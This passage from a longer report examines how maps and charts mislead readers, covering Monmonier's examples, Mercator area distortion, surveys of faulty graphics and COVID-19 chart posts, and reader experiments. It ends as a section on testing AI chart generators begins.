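A mapmaker who divides counts to get rates may still have several rates to choose from. When unemployment goes from 4 to 6 per cent, one mapmaker can report that it has risen by half. Another can map employment, which has gone from 96 to 94 per cent, and report a drop of about 2 per cent, and both calculations are right. Monmonier also shows that the starting date matters. A government would compare today's unemployment with a recent peak, while its opponents would compare it with a better year. A program could try several starting dates and report whether the trend changed direction, but it would need the earlier figures, which a mapmaker who wants to mislead is unlikely to supply.

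Choosing the better rate sometimes takes expert knowledge. Monmonier compares two maps of US death rates in 1960. One divides deaths by population. The other also adjusts for age, since a state with many old people will have more deaths even if its residents are healthy. Alaska's young population made its unadjusted rate misleadingly low, and the adjusted map shows that its death rate was high. Some southeastern states also stand out more after adjustment, while much of the Northeast and Midwest moves down a class. Both maps would satisfy a rule that every map must show a rate. A useful rule would have to account for the effect of age on deaths, and the program would need each state's age structure to apply it.

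### How much the Mercator projection enlarges

Projection can distort a world map in a way that anyone can calculate. On a globe, the circle of latitude at an angle φ from the equator is shorter than the equator by a factor of cos φ. The Mercator projection makes all these circles as long as the equator, so it stretches them by 1/cos φ. To keep local angles correct, it has to stretch north–south distances by the same amount. The enlargement of a small area is therefore

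area factor = (1/cos φ) × (1/cos φ) = 1/cos²φ

The factor is 1 at the equator, 4 at 60 degrees, where cos φ is a half, and about 10.5 at 72 degrees, roughly the latitude of central Greenland. This makes Greenland look as large as South America, which is really about eight times its size.

On 4 September 2026 the United Nations General Assembly voted by 164 to 1, with six abstentions and only the United States against, to encourage the use of Equal Earth, a 2018 projection that keeps areas in proportion. According to ABC News' *UN General Assembly endorses a new world map* (2026), Africa and Greenland look about the same size on a Mercator map, although Africa is 14 times larger. The report quotes Monmonier, who said that outside navigation there is "no point in using" the Mercator. The non-binding resolution also encourages international standards for showing the sizes of continents in digital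 and printed mapping tools, according to Xinhua's *UN adopts resolution in favor of Equal Earth cartographic projection* (2026). It asserts that the old maps have had cognitive and educational effects, but the projection formula can't support that claim about readers.

A program would be well suited to applying a standard like this, since the code that draws the map usually records the projection. It would also need to check how much of the world the map covers, because a blanket rule against the Mercator would flag thousands of harmless street maps along with the misleading world maps. Across a city at 60 degrees north that spans a fifth of a degree of latitude, the area factor varies by only about 1 per cent, so everything is enlarged almost equally and the projection won't mislead readers about the size of a park.

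### The number line, and more than one map

Monmonier recommends looking at the data before choosing class breaks, to avoid bad ones. The mapmaker draws a horizontal scale from the lowest value to the highest and puts a dot on it for every town, stacking the dots where values are equal. This makes clusters and gaps easy to see. Monmonier asks how the values are spread along the line and whether any break would mean something to the map's readers.

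For the 28 towns, the line leads him to five classes:

- 0.2, the seven towns along the bottom
- 0.7 to 0.9, six towns
- 1.3 to 2.0, ten towns
- 2.6 to 4.2, four towns
- 8.9, one town on its own

The resulting map clearly shows the rise towards the top right corner, and no class mixes very different towns. The break between 0.9 and 1.3 is also easy to interpret, because it separates towns with less than one television per household from towns with more.

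A program that simply cut the line at its four widest gaps would choose poor classes. The widest gap is between 4.2 and 8.9, and the next three are all between 2.0 and 4.2, so the program would put 23 towns in the lowest class and divide the other five among four classes, which is hardly better than equal intervals. Monmonier's breaks at 0.2 and 0.9 fall in narrower gaps. He chose the first to set apart the seven towns with the fewest televisions, and the second because its gap includes the meaningful rate of one set per household. More sophisticated algorithms search for the grouping that keeps similar values together, but Monmonier finds that in many cases the best grouping they find is not much better than one chosen by eye.

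The town at 8.9 has a figure more than twice as high as any other. It could be a typing error, or it could be the most interesting place on the map. A program can flag the figure, but someone has to go back to the source to find out which it is.

He also doesn't think mapmakers can avoid the problem by dropping classes and giving every value its own shade of grey. With 20 different values among the 28 towns, readers would struggle to match a town to the legend and might lose sight of the overall trend.

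No default classing can be right for every table, because the software's designers chose it without seeing the data or knowing who would read the map. Monmonier goes further and doubts that "which one is right?" is the question to ask. Giving readers several maps instead was expensive when he wrote, but a language model can now write code for a number line and half a dozen alternative maps in response to one request. The main drawback now is the time they take to read. An editor with room for only one map could still look at the alternatives first. If they all showed the same pattern, the choice of breaks would hardly matter. Otherwise, the caption could say that the pattern depends on the breaks.

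### How far invented towns can be trusted

The 28-town example is enough to prove that accurate data can produce contradictory maps, but it doesn't show that the contradiction is usually this severe. Monmonier gave his region one extreme town and seven with identical values, a mix poorly suited to equal intervals. If the 28 values had been evenly spaced from 0.2 to 8.9, equal intervals and quartiles would have put seven towns in each class and produced the same map.

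The examples don't show how readers respond either. Someone who glanced at the quartile map might think that televisions were plentiful in all eight of the darkest towns, even though the legend shows that the class starts at 1.9. Only experiments can show how many people would make that mistake.

Interviews by Narechania and colleagues offer some hints about how often mapmakers choose breaks badly. One specialist used the default in ArcGIS, the most popular commercial mapping program. Another worked on an annual report that kept the same method every year, whatever the new data looked like. That may be sensible if readers compare one year with the next, but it can leave a map with breaks that no longer suit its figures. The researchers found most of their 16 specialists by writing to organisations' contact addresses, so the answers can't give a rate for mapmakers in general. Estimating that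 rate would require collecting published maps and charts and counting the faults in them.

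## What surveys of misleading charts in circulation show

Two research teams have made collections of this kind, and their results differ, largely because they looked in different places. In one collection, made up of faulty graphics, more than half had a design fault such as a cut-off axis. In the other, a sample of social media posts, only about one in eight had such a fault, and posts with bad arguments were no more likely to have one than the rest.

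### Graphics that people had complained about

For *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022), Lo, Gupta and colleagues looked for kinds of misleading graphic beyond the few that researchers kept discussing. They paired ten search words, such as "misleading" and "deceptive", with five words for a chart, and ran the 50 combinations through three search engines and three social media platforms. They also collected every thread on r/dataisugly, a Reddit forum for misleading or badly made charts. This gave them 129,125 images in February 2021.

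The team shuffled the images and examined 6,500 of them. Only 1,979 were single graphics of a common type, and 1,143 of those had at least one fault. Two researchers coded the first 1,000 images separately and settled their disagreements, then one of them coded the rest. The team stopped after finding no new kind of fault in 100 faulty graphics in a row.

The survey found 74 kinds of fault, which it calls issues, in 1,143 graphics. It sorted them into 12 categories across five stages, from choosing the data to interpreting the message. The most common issue was the truncated axis, which starts above zero and makes small differences look large. Three-dimensional effects and missing titles came next. Some issues make a graphic useless but not deceptive. For example, readers may be unable to conclude anything from a chart with no axis titles or units. The 1,143 graphics are therefore all faulty,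 but not all misleading.

Several issues concern maps. "Missing normalization", "map projection distortion" and "ineffective color scheme" match faults that Monmonier lists, though the team found no case of anyone using a projection to deceive on purpose. "Hidden distribution" includes two-colour election maps, which show an area that one party won with 50.1 per cent entirely in that party's colour and leave out the other 49.9 per cent.

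One of the examples of an inverted scale is a choropleth map that ranked US states by how dependent they were and gave the least dependent the strongest colour. A reader who took strong colour to mean "more" would have got the ranking backwards.

Some graphics turned up many times in the collection, so a fault can seem common because one example of it is famous. A chart known as "Gun deaths in Florida" has a vertical axis that runs downwards, which makes a rise in deaths look like a fall. It accounted for 11 of the 19 inverted axes.

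### COVID-19 charts on Twitter

For *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (2023), Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues recorded 2.2 billion tweets between 15 May 2020 and 6 September 2021, each containing at least one of 585 terms that Twitter associated with the pandemic. They kept original English posts that had an image, drew a random sample, and trained two programs to pick out posts likely to contain a chart. They then checked 33,808 posts by hand and found 9,958 with a relevant chart or map.

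Four raters then tried to judge which charts in 400 posts were deceptive, but they could not agree. They scored 0.243 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The measure's inventor recommends discarding results below 0.667. The raters had looked at different features of the charts, and their own views of the pandemic had influenced their judgments.

Lisnic and colleagues used the poster's own words instead. They separated neutral posts, such as daily updates, from "opinion" posts, which used a chart as the main support for an argument. They counted an opinion post as misleading if its reading of the chart contained a reasoning error. One author coded the whole sample. The main results have different denominators, which are easy to mix up:

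| Finding | Posts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the chart to argue for an opinion | 1,539 | 9,958 posts | 15% |
| Contained a reasoning error | 1,291 | 1,539 opinion posts | 84% |
| Broke a common design guideline | 1,233 | 9,958 posts | 12% |
| Broke a guideline as well as containing a reasoning error | about 140 | 1,291 misleading posts | 11% |
| Misread the chart itself | 10 | 1,291 misleading posts | 0.8% |
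| Reused a chart from a reputable source | 5,506 | 9,958 posts | 55% |

The 84 per cent is a share of the posts that made an argument. Misleading posts made up only 13 per cent of the whole sample. Some posts labelled misleading had true conclusions. For example, one argued that vaccines work because only one of 102,000 vaccinated people had died, but the chart couldn't support that conclusion without a death rate for unvaccinated people.

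The most common error, found in 691 posts, was claiming a cause that the chart could not establish. In one example, someone marked the start of Uruguay's vaccination campaign on a graph of the country's cases, which rose steeply afterwards, and implied that the vaccine was to blame. People chose data or dates that suited their argument in 575 posts, and set an arbitrary threshold in 453, for example by calling a 15 per cent rise in deaths too small to matter. A post could contain more than one of these errors.

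Many of these charts would pass both a data check and a design check. One person used a chart to compare Iceland, where most people had been vaccinated, with Nigeria, where few had, and pointed out that Iceland had 119 times as many cases. Iceland was also doing more than 200 times as many tests per person, but the person ignored the chart's warning about limited testing.

Only ten posters misread the chart itself, and one of these cases resembles the examples in Monmonier's chapter on data maps. A map of COVID-19 cases in North America used counties for the United States and whole provinces for Canada, and did not adjust for population. The map looked much emptier in Canada, and the poster credited Canada's stricter restrictions. In another case, a chart of Kansas counties had two vertical axes with different ranges. The line for counties with mask mandates appeared lower, although their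 case rates were higher.

Design faults were no more common in bad arguments. They appeared in 12 per cent of both opinion and neutral posts, and in roughly a fifth of the 248 opinion posts without a reasoning error, a figure calculated by subtraction. A linter with the same rules would have flagged 1,233 posts but caught only about 140 of the 1,291 misleading ones. The other flagged charts may still mislead, because the researchers did not look for reasoning errors in neutral posts and accept that a truncated axis may deceive somebody.

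Only one person coded the full sample, which is a weakness. That coder found reasoning errors in 95 per cent of posts against measures such as masks and lockdowns, and in 62 per cent of posts in favour. The gap may be real, but it may also partly reflect the coder's own views, since the four raters had already shown how far personal views can affect such judgements. The count of design faults is less likely to be affected, because spotting an upside-down axis takes little judgement.

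### Good charts with new captions

The reused charts came from governments, news outlets and data websites such as Our World in Data. Their share was 58 per cent among opinion posts, slightly higher than in the whole sample. Lisnic and colleagues call such charts "vulnerable" because their makers plotted accurate data with no clear intention to misinform, but left out context that would have prevented a false reading.

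Their clearest example is a chart from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts. Most of the cases were among vaccinated people, and someone who posted the chart concluded that the vaccinated were "super-spreaders". But most people there had been vaccinated, so they would make up many of the cases even if the vaccine worked well. The CDC's report explained this in its text, but a screenshot of the chart omits that explanation. The researchers recommend showing the vaccination rate on the chart itself.

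People can also use the same graphic to support opposite claims. Crystal Lee and colleagues found that groups for and against masks did this, as Lisnic (2025) describes in *Designing Resilient Visualizations Toward More Accurate Data Discourse*. Checking the graphic alone would give the same result for both groups.

### Why the two surveys disagree

Lisnic and colleagues judged that 57 per cent of the graphics in Lo and colleagues' earlier collection had faults roughly equivalent to a broken design guideline, compared with 12 per cent of the Twitter posts they studied. In the earlier collection, 18 per cent of the graphics had a truncated or badly chosen axis, while 1 per cent of the Twitter posts had a truncated axis. Only 7 per cent of the graphics in the earlier collection were plotted faithfully but carried a misleading message.

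The earlier collection contains only graphics in which somebody had noticed a fault, or at least discussed one. An upside-down axis is easy to spot and fun to share, but a well-drawn graph of Uruguay's cases looks like any other graph, and people who agree with its caption have no reason to report it. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses faults nobody has spotted, and they suspect there are many. They name distorted map projections as one fault that people seldom point out.

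The teams also judged different things. Lo and colleagues looked for faults in a graphic, with the surrounding page as context. On Twitter, the reasoning error was usually in the poster's text, so a collection of the same charts without the posts would have lost most of the errors.

The Twitter codebook also had no category specifically for faults of projection, areal units or missing places. It listed seven design faults: truncated, dual and inverted axes, values shown as areas or volumes, uneven bins, and unclear or inappropriate encoding. The map of North America may have counted as "inappropriate encoding", but a neat choropleth map with a school cropped out would have counted as having no design fault. So the 12 per cent is not an estimate of how often the faults on Monmonier's list occur, and neither survey provides one.

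Anyone who builds a test for AI has to choose between these definitions of a misleading chart. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) defines misleading charts as ones that distort the data, typically by breaking design principles. It presents *Misviz*, a set of 2,604 real graphics labelled using 12 types of misleader.

### The missing readers

Neither team asked readers what they believed. On Twitter, the only evidence of a false belief is what a poster wrote, and some posters may not have believed what they wrote. The evidence doesn't support the claim in *How People Actually Lie With Charts*, the Visualization Design Lab's own summary for a general audience, that of the charts with visual tricks, "almost none of them actually fooled anyone". Someone who writes a post about a chart has usually looked at it for a while, as the researchers point out, but someone scrolling past may see only a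 line that falls to the bottom of the frame.

In *Yeah, this graph doesn't show that*, Lisnic, Lex and Kogan (2024) counted the responses to the 8,898 posts that were still public. Posts that interpreted a chart were shared about twice as often as posts that did not, whether or not the interpretation was accurate. Misleading interpretations drew 60 per cent more replies than accurate ones, and some of the replies explained the error well. These counts don't measure belief either, because a person can share a chart to mock it, or believe it and say nothing.

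The Twitter results come from one subject, one language and one platform. The researchers expect them to hold for other subjects where policy affects economic or health outcomes, but they did not test this. The pandemic was unusual because official charts were widely available, updated daily and free to copy. A property developer who needs a map for a planning board has no such supply and must have one drawn, which gives more opportunity for the tricks Monmonier describes. Both collections end in 2021, before it was common to ask a chatbot for a chart.

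### Monmonier's list beside four others

Two further lists help to show what is particular to Monmonier's. Hullman and Diakopoulos (2011), in *Visualization Rhetoric*, studied 51 professional online graphics, many of them from news outlets such as The New York Times and the BBC. They describe five kinds of rhetoric, by which they mean choices that make some interpretations more likely than others:

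- *Information access* rhetoric limits what readers see. A chart in The Economist counted only light vehicles for some countries and all vehicles for others.
- *Provenance* rhetoric tells readers where the data came from and how far to trust them.
- *Mapping* rhetoric works through the link between data and marks, such as red and blue for political parties.
- *Linguistic* rhetoric uses devices such as irony and rhetorical questions, often in titles.
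- *Procedural* rhetoric steers the user of an interactive graphic through default views, menus and suggested searches.

This is not a list of faults, because a designer has to leave something out and choose a default view, and citing a source is usually good practice.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, used 34 earlier works and 700 real cases to sort problems under six headings: data, analysis, visual encoding, text, reasoning and the biases of the audience. The cases were 300 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or partly true, 200 items from research collections (including 100 of the Twitter posts), and 200 from three websites that dispute mainstream climate science or oppose compulsory vaccination. In the cases from research collections, the most common problem was text that didn't match the chart, at 42 per cent. They chose cases likely to have problems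 and say that their figures are not estimates of prevalence.

The table shows where each list covers eight features of misleading maps and charts. A phrase in a cell is the nearest heading or example in that list.

| Feature | Monmonier | Hullman and Diakopoulos | Lo and colleagues | Lisnic and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Areal units | Yes | Aggregated values | Wrong level of aggregation | One example | Aggregation |
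| Cropping | Yes | Limited axis range | Selected period | Selected period | Selected period |
| Omitted places | Yes | Omitted data | Selective data | Selective data | Selective data |
| Arrows and place names | Yes | Visual metaphor | Annotations | Annotations | Annotations |
| Interaction | 2018 edition | Yes | No | Dashboard screenshots | No |
| Text with the graphic | Titles | Titles and notes | Titles and claims | Text of the post | Mismatch with chart |
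| Causal claims | Paired maps only | Mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Monmonier is usefully specific about geography. The other lists would reasonably put a missing township under "selective data" or "cherry-picking", but a checker who has only that heading may not think to ask for a list of settlements. His chapter on propaganda also covers two things that a program looking for faulty axes would miss: arrows, which can make a troop movement look like a threat, and place names, which can suggest whom a region belongs to.

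Fu and colleagues add "scope dilution", which is almost the reverse of his cropping. It makes a problem look small by showing it against a much larger range or total. Some of their examples compare today's climate with millions of years of the earth's history, or the loss of ice with the total volume of the glaciers. A rule against tight cropping would not catch these, because they leave out nothing relevant.

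Monmonier discusses the title a mapmaker chooses, but the main gap in his list is what happens after publication, such as a stranger adding a caption to a screenshot. Fu and colleagues use the Florida chart to show how much the caption matters. Its designer reportedly ran the axis downwards to suggest dripping blood. The chart could still mislead readers if the caption says that deaths rose, though it would agree with its text. A caption saying that deaths fell would make the chart and caption together false.

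Monmonier's list also includes little about causal claims. He shows how class breaks can make two maps look related, but more than half of the misleading Twitter posts stated or implied that one thing had caused another. Interactive websites make such claims easy to illustrate, since users can keep choosing countries until two lines fit their argument. The most common combination in the misleading posts was a dashboard screenshot, selective data and a causal claim. Someone using only Monmonier's list would find little wrong with the graph of Uruguay's cases, and someone using only the seven Twitter design codes would pass the South African tourist map.

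## What experiments with readers show

To fill the gap that both surveys left, experimenters show people a graphic and ask what they believe. In these experiments, some of the distortions on the usual lists fooled most readers, while others fooled hardly any. A title can also change what people remember of a chart, even when both are accurate.

### How to measure an impression

To test whether a design misleads readers, experimenters draw the same data twice, once faithfully and once with the suspected distortion, and randomly assign each person to see one version. With enough people, the two groups should be similar in education, eyesight and politics, so any difference in their answers is probably due to the graphic. Experimenters with fewer volunteers can show everyone both versions in random order, with a long gap between them, and compare each person's answers.

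Experiments need to include a faithful version of the chart for comparison, because people misread good charts too. Rho, Rau and colleagues (2024), in *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs*, asked students to rank pie chart slices by size. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong even with plain, flat pies. Someone who tested only tilted, three-dimensional pies would have blamed the tilt for all the errors.

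The question also has to suit the suspected deception. A truncated axis exaggerates a difference, whereas an upside-down axis reverses it. Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015) treated these as separate kinds of deception in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* According to Ezera's (2016) summary for the charting company Infogram, they tested exaggeration with "how much" questions and reversal with "what" questions.

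Questions about single values, such as how many refugees Spain accepted, show whether people can read a chart. To find out what impression the chart left, the experimenter takes it away and asks readers to give its main message in their own words. If the chart might persuade people, the experimenter can also ask for their opinion on the issue before and after they see it. The average change can be zero even when opinions change, because some people may move towards the message while others move away from it. Heyer, Raveendranath and Reda looked for movement in both directions in *Pushing the (Visual) Narrative*.

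### Distorted charts

Pandey and colleagues tested four distorted charts on 330 people recruited online. Ezera reports that the distortions led to major misreadings, but four charts were too few to rank the many faults described in textbooks.

Rho and colleagues tested 14 misleading features. For each feature, they drew four pairs of graphics, each with a faithful and a distorted version, and showed all 112 graphics to 78 undergraduates at a US university. A video told the students to work quickly, as if scrolling through social media. The researchers dropped ten students who failed simple check questions and analysed data from the other 68.

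| Feature | Right answers, faithful version | Right answers, distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Line chart, uneven time intervals | 95% | 8% |
| Line chart, upside-down vertical axis | 97% | 17% |
| Scatterplot, reversed horizontal axis | 98% | 27% |
| Line chart, two vertical axes | 81% | 16% |
| Scatterplot, logarithmic axis | 98% | 37% |
| Pie chart, three-dimensional | 75% | 21% |
| Pie chart, three-dimensional with one slice pulled out | 70% | 21% |
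| Bar chart, three-dimensional | 90% | 52% |
| Line chart, truncated axis | 88% | 59% |
| Bar chart, truncated axis | 87% | 61% |
| Map, reversed colour scale | 98% | 85% |
| Bar chart, pictures for bars | 96% | 92% |
| Bar chart, axis extended far too high | 90% | 92% |
| Line chart, axis extended far too high | 90% | 93% |

The students seem to have assumed, without checking the labels, that values rise upwards and to the right and that time passes evenly along the axis. Readers who assumed the same of Georgia's chart would have missed its jumbled dates, although Rho and colleagues tested uneven intervals, not dates out of order.

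Replacing bars with pictures or extending an axis too far made the students' estimates hardly any worse. But they were asked only to estimate values, not to judge whether the changes looked important. An axis that runs far too high flattens a line, much like the "scope dilution" that Fu and colleagues describe, so a reader could estimate the values correctly and still conclude that little had changed.

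Rho and colleagues also concluded that truncated axes and reversed map colours had little deceptive effect, which is hard to reconcile with their own percentages. They judged each effect by its *odds ratio*, which is the odds of a right answer with the ordinary version divided by the odds with the misleading one. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. For line charts, truncating the axis lowered the odds from 0.878 ÷ 0.122, or about 7.2, to 0.591 ÷ 0.409, or about 1.4, so the odds ratio from these raw averages is about 5. The paper gives 1.508, which is close to 0.878 ÷ 0.591, the ratio of the two shares of right answers. On the paper's own scale, an odds ratio of 5 is a medium effect. The same calculation for reversed map colours gives about 7.5, a large effect, because hardly anybody misread the ordinary map.

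The percentages are a safer guide, but they don't give a strict ranking either, because some questions offered a choice of answers, others asked for a number, and the pie charts required students to put every slice in the right order. Scientists use logarithmic axes for good reasons, not as a trick. The low score shows that most of these students couldn't read one in a hurry.

In *Truncating the Y-Axis*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri asked people how large a difference seemed. Truncated axes made differences seem larger, even in designs that signalled the truncation. Labelling a distortion, as SAS did with an asterisk in Georgia, may therefore not remove its effect.

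Accurate text may do little to stop a deceptive chart from misleading readers. O'Brien (2017) showed 256 people either faithful or deceptive charts with explanatory text. In *Understanding Reader Takeaways in Thematic Maps*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) summarize O'Brien's published work with Claire Lauer, reporting that techniques such as truncated and upside-down axes misled people even when the text was accurate.

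### Two true titles for one chart

The text on a chart can itself mislead. Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018), in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, used a chart on which the United States ranked third for the number of Syrian refugees it had accepted but last for refugees as a share of its population. One title said the US had accepted more refugees than the UK, Italy, Russia and Finland combined. The other said it had accepted a lower percentage than the UK, Spain, Finland and Australia. A second chart showed that the US defence budget had fallen as a share of the economy but drifted upwards in constant dollars, and each of its two possible titles described one of these trends.

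The 104 participants matched the US population in age, income and education. Each saw both charts, one with a title that suited their existing opinion and one with a title that went against it. They then wrote down each chart's main message from memory. About half of the messages were neutral. Of the 101 that leaned one way, 77 leaned the same way as the title. Among the 101 messages, 80 per cent of those written after a title in favour of the policy were also in favour, compared with 31 per cent of those written after the opposing title.

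Most participants didn't notice. At least 80 per cent rated the information as neutral, often because it consisted of statistics, and a third couldn't remember either title. One wrote that the title "was not important enough to save to memory", even though they had given its content as the chart's main message.

The researchers also asked people, before and after they saw the charts, whether the US should admit more refugees and whether it should spend more on its military. The slant of the title did not significantly affect how these opinions changed. With 104 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a single chart is unlikely to reverse someone's opinion on refugees. The titles did change what people thought the charts showed, and an impression check tests that kind of belief.

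A chart's title can be slanted even when its writer isn't trying to persuade anyone. In a separate experiment, Kong and colleagues asked people to write a neutral title for the same charts, with the word "neutral" in bold, and about 30 per cent of the titles were slanted. A program would have trouble catching such titles by comparing them with the data, because many are true.

Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019) ran a follow-up experiment, reported in *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*, using titles that didn't match the charts. One hundred people saw a chart that faded the data described in the title and emphasised the rest. Another 100 saw a chart that left out the data described in the title.

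| Main message recalled | Title's data faded | Title's data missing |
|---|---|---|
| General topic only | 105 | 93 |
| Agreed with the title | 68 | 64 |
| Agreed with the chart | 27 | 41 |

More people followed the title than the chart, even when nothing in the chart supported the title. The title shaped only about a third of the answers, though, compared with 65 per cent in the 2018 experiment. Among people shown a title about a rising defence budget, 22 remembered a fall and only 13 a rise. Between 72 and 87 per cent still called the information neutral. When the chart lacked the data described in the title, people still called the title appropriate in 60 per cent of responses.

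Fan and colleagues describe the research on text and pictures as polarised, because other researchers have found that a prominent feature of a chart outweighs its caption. Both findings can be true if readers turn to the title mainly when the picture has no obvious point. A chart with two lines going different ways, like the defence chart, probably has no obvious point.

Readers also form impressions of things that aren't in the data. *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (2025) examines the social inferences people draw from a graphic, comparing versions with the original text to versions with the message obscured. These inferences arise from the design and the subject together, so questions about the numbers alone would not reveal them.

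### Experiments with maps

Fan and colleagues gave 103 people in the US annotated maps of subjects such as income, unemployment and farmers' markets. Some were choropleth maps, some were contour maps, which join places with equal values, and some showed every state as a hexagon of the same size. For each map, people wrote one to five points worth remembering and said how much each came from the map or from the notes on it. Raters then sorted the 4,644 points by whether each concerned a county, a state or a region, and whether it gave a statistic, a pattern or background information.

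When the notes gave background information instead of statistics, the odds that a reader's point went beyond plain statistics were 25 times as high. On choropleth maps, notes about trends or background also roughly halved the odds that people relied more on the map than on the text. This effect was stronger on the hexagon maps and too small to be sure of on the contour maps. The odds of a broader point, for example about a region instead of a state, were almost 11 times as high with a choropleth map as with a contour map.

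So whoever writes the notes on a map has a good deal of control over what people take from it. But the raters didn't score whether the points were true, so the experiment can't show that anyone was misled. Fan and colleagues also kept the colours, the method for setting class breaks and the neutral wording of the titles the same throughout, to stop them affecting the results. These are among the choices Monmonier worries about most.

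Cynthia Brewer and Linda Pickle varied the class breaks in a 2002 experiment with 56 people and several series of US mortality maps. Quantiles were among the best of seven methods of setting the breaks for general map reading. People also compared maps about 20 per cent more accurately when the maps shared a legend, which is evidence against Georgia's practice of changing the breaks from day to day. The experiment doesn't show how far a campaigner could sway people by setting breaks to suit an argument, because the mapmakers weren't trying to persuade anyone.

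The evidence that the Mercator projection distorts people's sense of area is weaker than its critics suggest. In 2009 Sarah Battersby and Daniel Montello reported an experiment in which people estimated the areas of regions of the world from memory. The estimates showed little sign of the Mercator's distortion of area. This counts against the UN resolution's claim that such maps have had lasting cognitive effects, but it doesn't show what people conclude while looking at a Mercator map.

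Official hurricane maps confuse people even though they follow a sensible rule. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone along a storm's forecast path to show where the centre of the storm will probably go. The cone widens because forecasts are less certain further ahead. In a 2016 experiment, Ian Ruginski and colleagues showed people different versions of a forecast, and those who saw a cone were more likely to think that the storm itself would grow. The cone's boundaries are correct and it breaks none of Monmonier's rules, so a designer would probably learn that readers make this mistake only by asking them.

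### Guardrails on a persuasive chart

Experimenters can also test remedies. In *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026) studied "guardrails". These are extra lines that show how other countries or companies have done, so that nobody can present one line in isolation.

The participants saw accurate charts with captions that claimed too much. In one scenario, a colleague in public health recommended a country's COVID-19 measures as "one of the most effective", although about 65 per cent of countries had fewer cases per person. In the other, a financial adviser praised a share that had outperformed only about 35 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500 index. Each person saw one chart without guardrails and two with guardrails, which were different sets of five grey, dashed lines. They rated the chart's trustworthiness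 and context on seven-point scales, and guessed the country's or share's rank on a scale from 0 to 100.

Among the 487 people in the analysis, guardrails modestly reduced the average error in guessed rank, by 5.3 points for countries and 3.25 for shares. Ratings of context rose much more, by about 1.5 points out of seven, and trust rose by about half a point.

Lines picked at random raised trust about as much as lines picked with care, but the choice of lines did affect accuracy. Lines that showed the spread of the whole dataset, such as those for companies near the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, gave people a better idea of the rank. Lines for similar countries did not, and in the COVID-19 scenario people who saw them guessed less accurately than people who saw no guardrails.

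The researchers had asked ChatGPT for these similar countries. For Germany, it chose France, the Netherlands, Austria, Sweden and Denmark. This reasonable-sounding comparison can make Germany look better than it is if all five countries have many cases by world standards. An AI system that adds "relevant" comparisons to a chart could mislead people in the same way without plotting anything false.

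The rise in trust is hard to interpret. More context is a good reason to trust a chart, but people may not have judged this chart separately from its exaggerated caption. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, simple grey lines had made people more sceptical. People's guesses of rank are better evidence because they can be checked against the right answer. Designers also can't rely on people's preferences to decide which context to add. When asked to choose, people favoured similar countries or companies about as often as percentile lines, whether the task was to judge overall rank or to compare like with like.

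In *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019) tried a different remedy for truncated axes. They showed the distorted view only briefly, which reduced the exaggeration under some conditions.

Nadib and colleagues paid their 500 recruits $2.10 each, about $1,050 in all, for a median of just under seven minutes' work. A health department could afford such a test for a page that people consult every day, but paying for one for every chart a chatbot draws would be impractical. This is one reason to see whether AI models can stand in for readers.

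### Which of Monmonier's devices have evidence behind them

These experiments cover Monmonier's list unevenly.

| Device | Nearest experiment | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted title | Kong and colleagues, 2018 | Changed the message they recalled, but not measurably their opinions |
| Colours in a misleading order | Rho and colleagues | Right answers fell from 98 to 85 per cent |
| Data without context | Nadib and colleagues | Rank guesses were slightly worse without the right context |
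| Choice of class breaks | Brewer and Pickle | Changed how accurately they read maps |
| Notes on the map | Fan and colleagues | Changed the kind of point they took away, with no score for truth |
| Mercator projection | Battersby and Montello | Little trace in areas estimated from memory |
| Omitted places, cropping, distracting detail, creative generalisation | None of these | Unknown |

The devices in the last row are also the hardest for a program to detect, but they wouldn't be hard to test on people. An experimenter could show half of a mock planning board a map of a proposed landfill with a school next door, show the other half the same map cropped to leave out the school, and ask everyone whether children spend time near the site. Most of the second group would presumably get it wrong. The number who said they couldn't tell from the map would be a more useful result.

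### Lasting beliefs, real stakes and several right answers

Kong, Rho, Fan, Nadib and their colleagues all measured beliefs in a single sitting, which typically lasted between seven and 25 minutes. None of them checked later whether people still believed what the chart had suggested. Such beliefs may fade quickly, but Nadib and colleagues cite research on "belief echoes", in which false information keeps affecting people's attitudes after they have seen a clear correction.

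The participants also had nothing at stake. None of them bought the recommended share or had to decide whether to leave home before a hurricane. People with money at stake might read the labels more carefully, and frightened people might read them less carefully, but these experiments can't show whether they do. Telling participants to hurry makes sense in a test of how people read social media, but less sense in a test of how planning board members read documents, because they may have the map for weeks.

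Small samples make it hard to know which readers are most at risk. *Measuring Real World Understanding of Patterns in Data Graphics* (2025) points out that many earlier studies had too few participants to show much about differences between groups. The 68 people in Rho and colleagues' analysis were all students at one university and may read charts better than the public does.

Finally, an impression check needs a right answer, and some data allow several. Neither title on the refugee chart was wrong, so a tester can't mark people down for recalling one message rather than the other, but can ask about both facts. Someone who knows that the US accepted more refugees than Italy, but a smaller percentage than Spain, has understood the chart, whichever fact they consider more important. Someone who believes that the US was generous by both measures, or by neither, has been misled. The chart can't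 show whether the US had done enough, so a tester who marked one opinion on that as correct would be adding their own slant.

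## Tests of AI systems that make maps and charts

With graphics made by AI, the data check should come first, because impression checks and design checks are reliable only if the graphic plots the right numbers. If it doesn't, someone who reads it perfectly will come away with a false belief, and a tester who hasn't checked the numbers will blame the design. Likewise, a map of miscalculated rates is wrong even if its class breaks are well chosen. Gartner's 2025 proposal, *How to trust AI-generated maps*, also starts with the quality and origin of the data and a comparison with authoritative maps, but it doesn't test its criteria on any maps.

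This order is also practical because AI systems in recent tests often got the numbers wrong in graphics that looked fine.

### Plausible charts with wrong values

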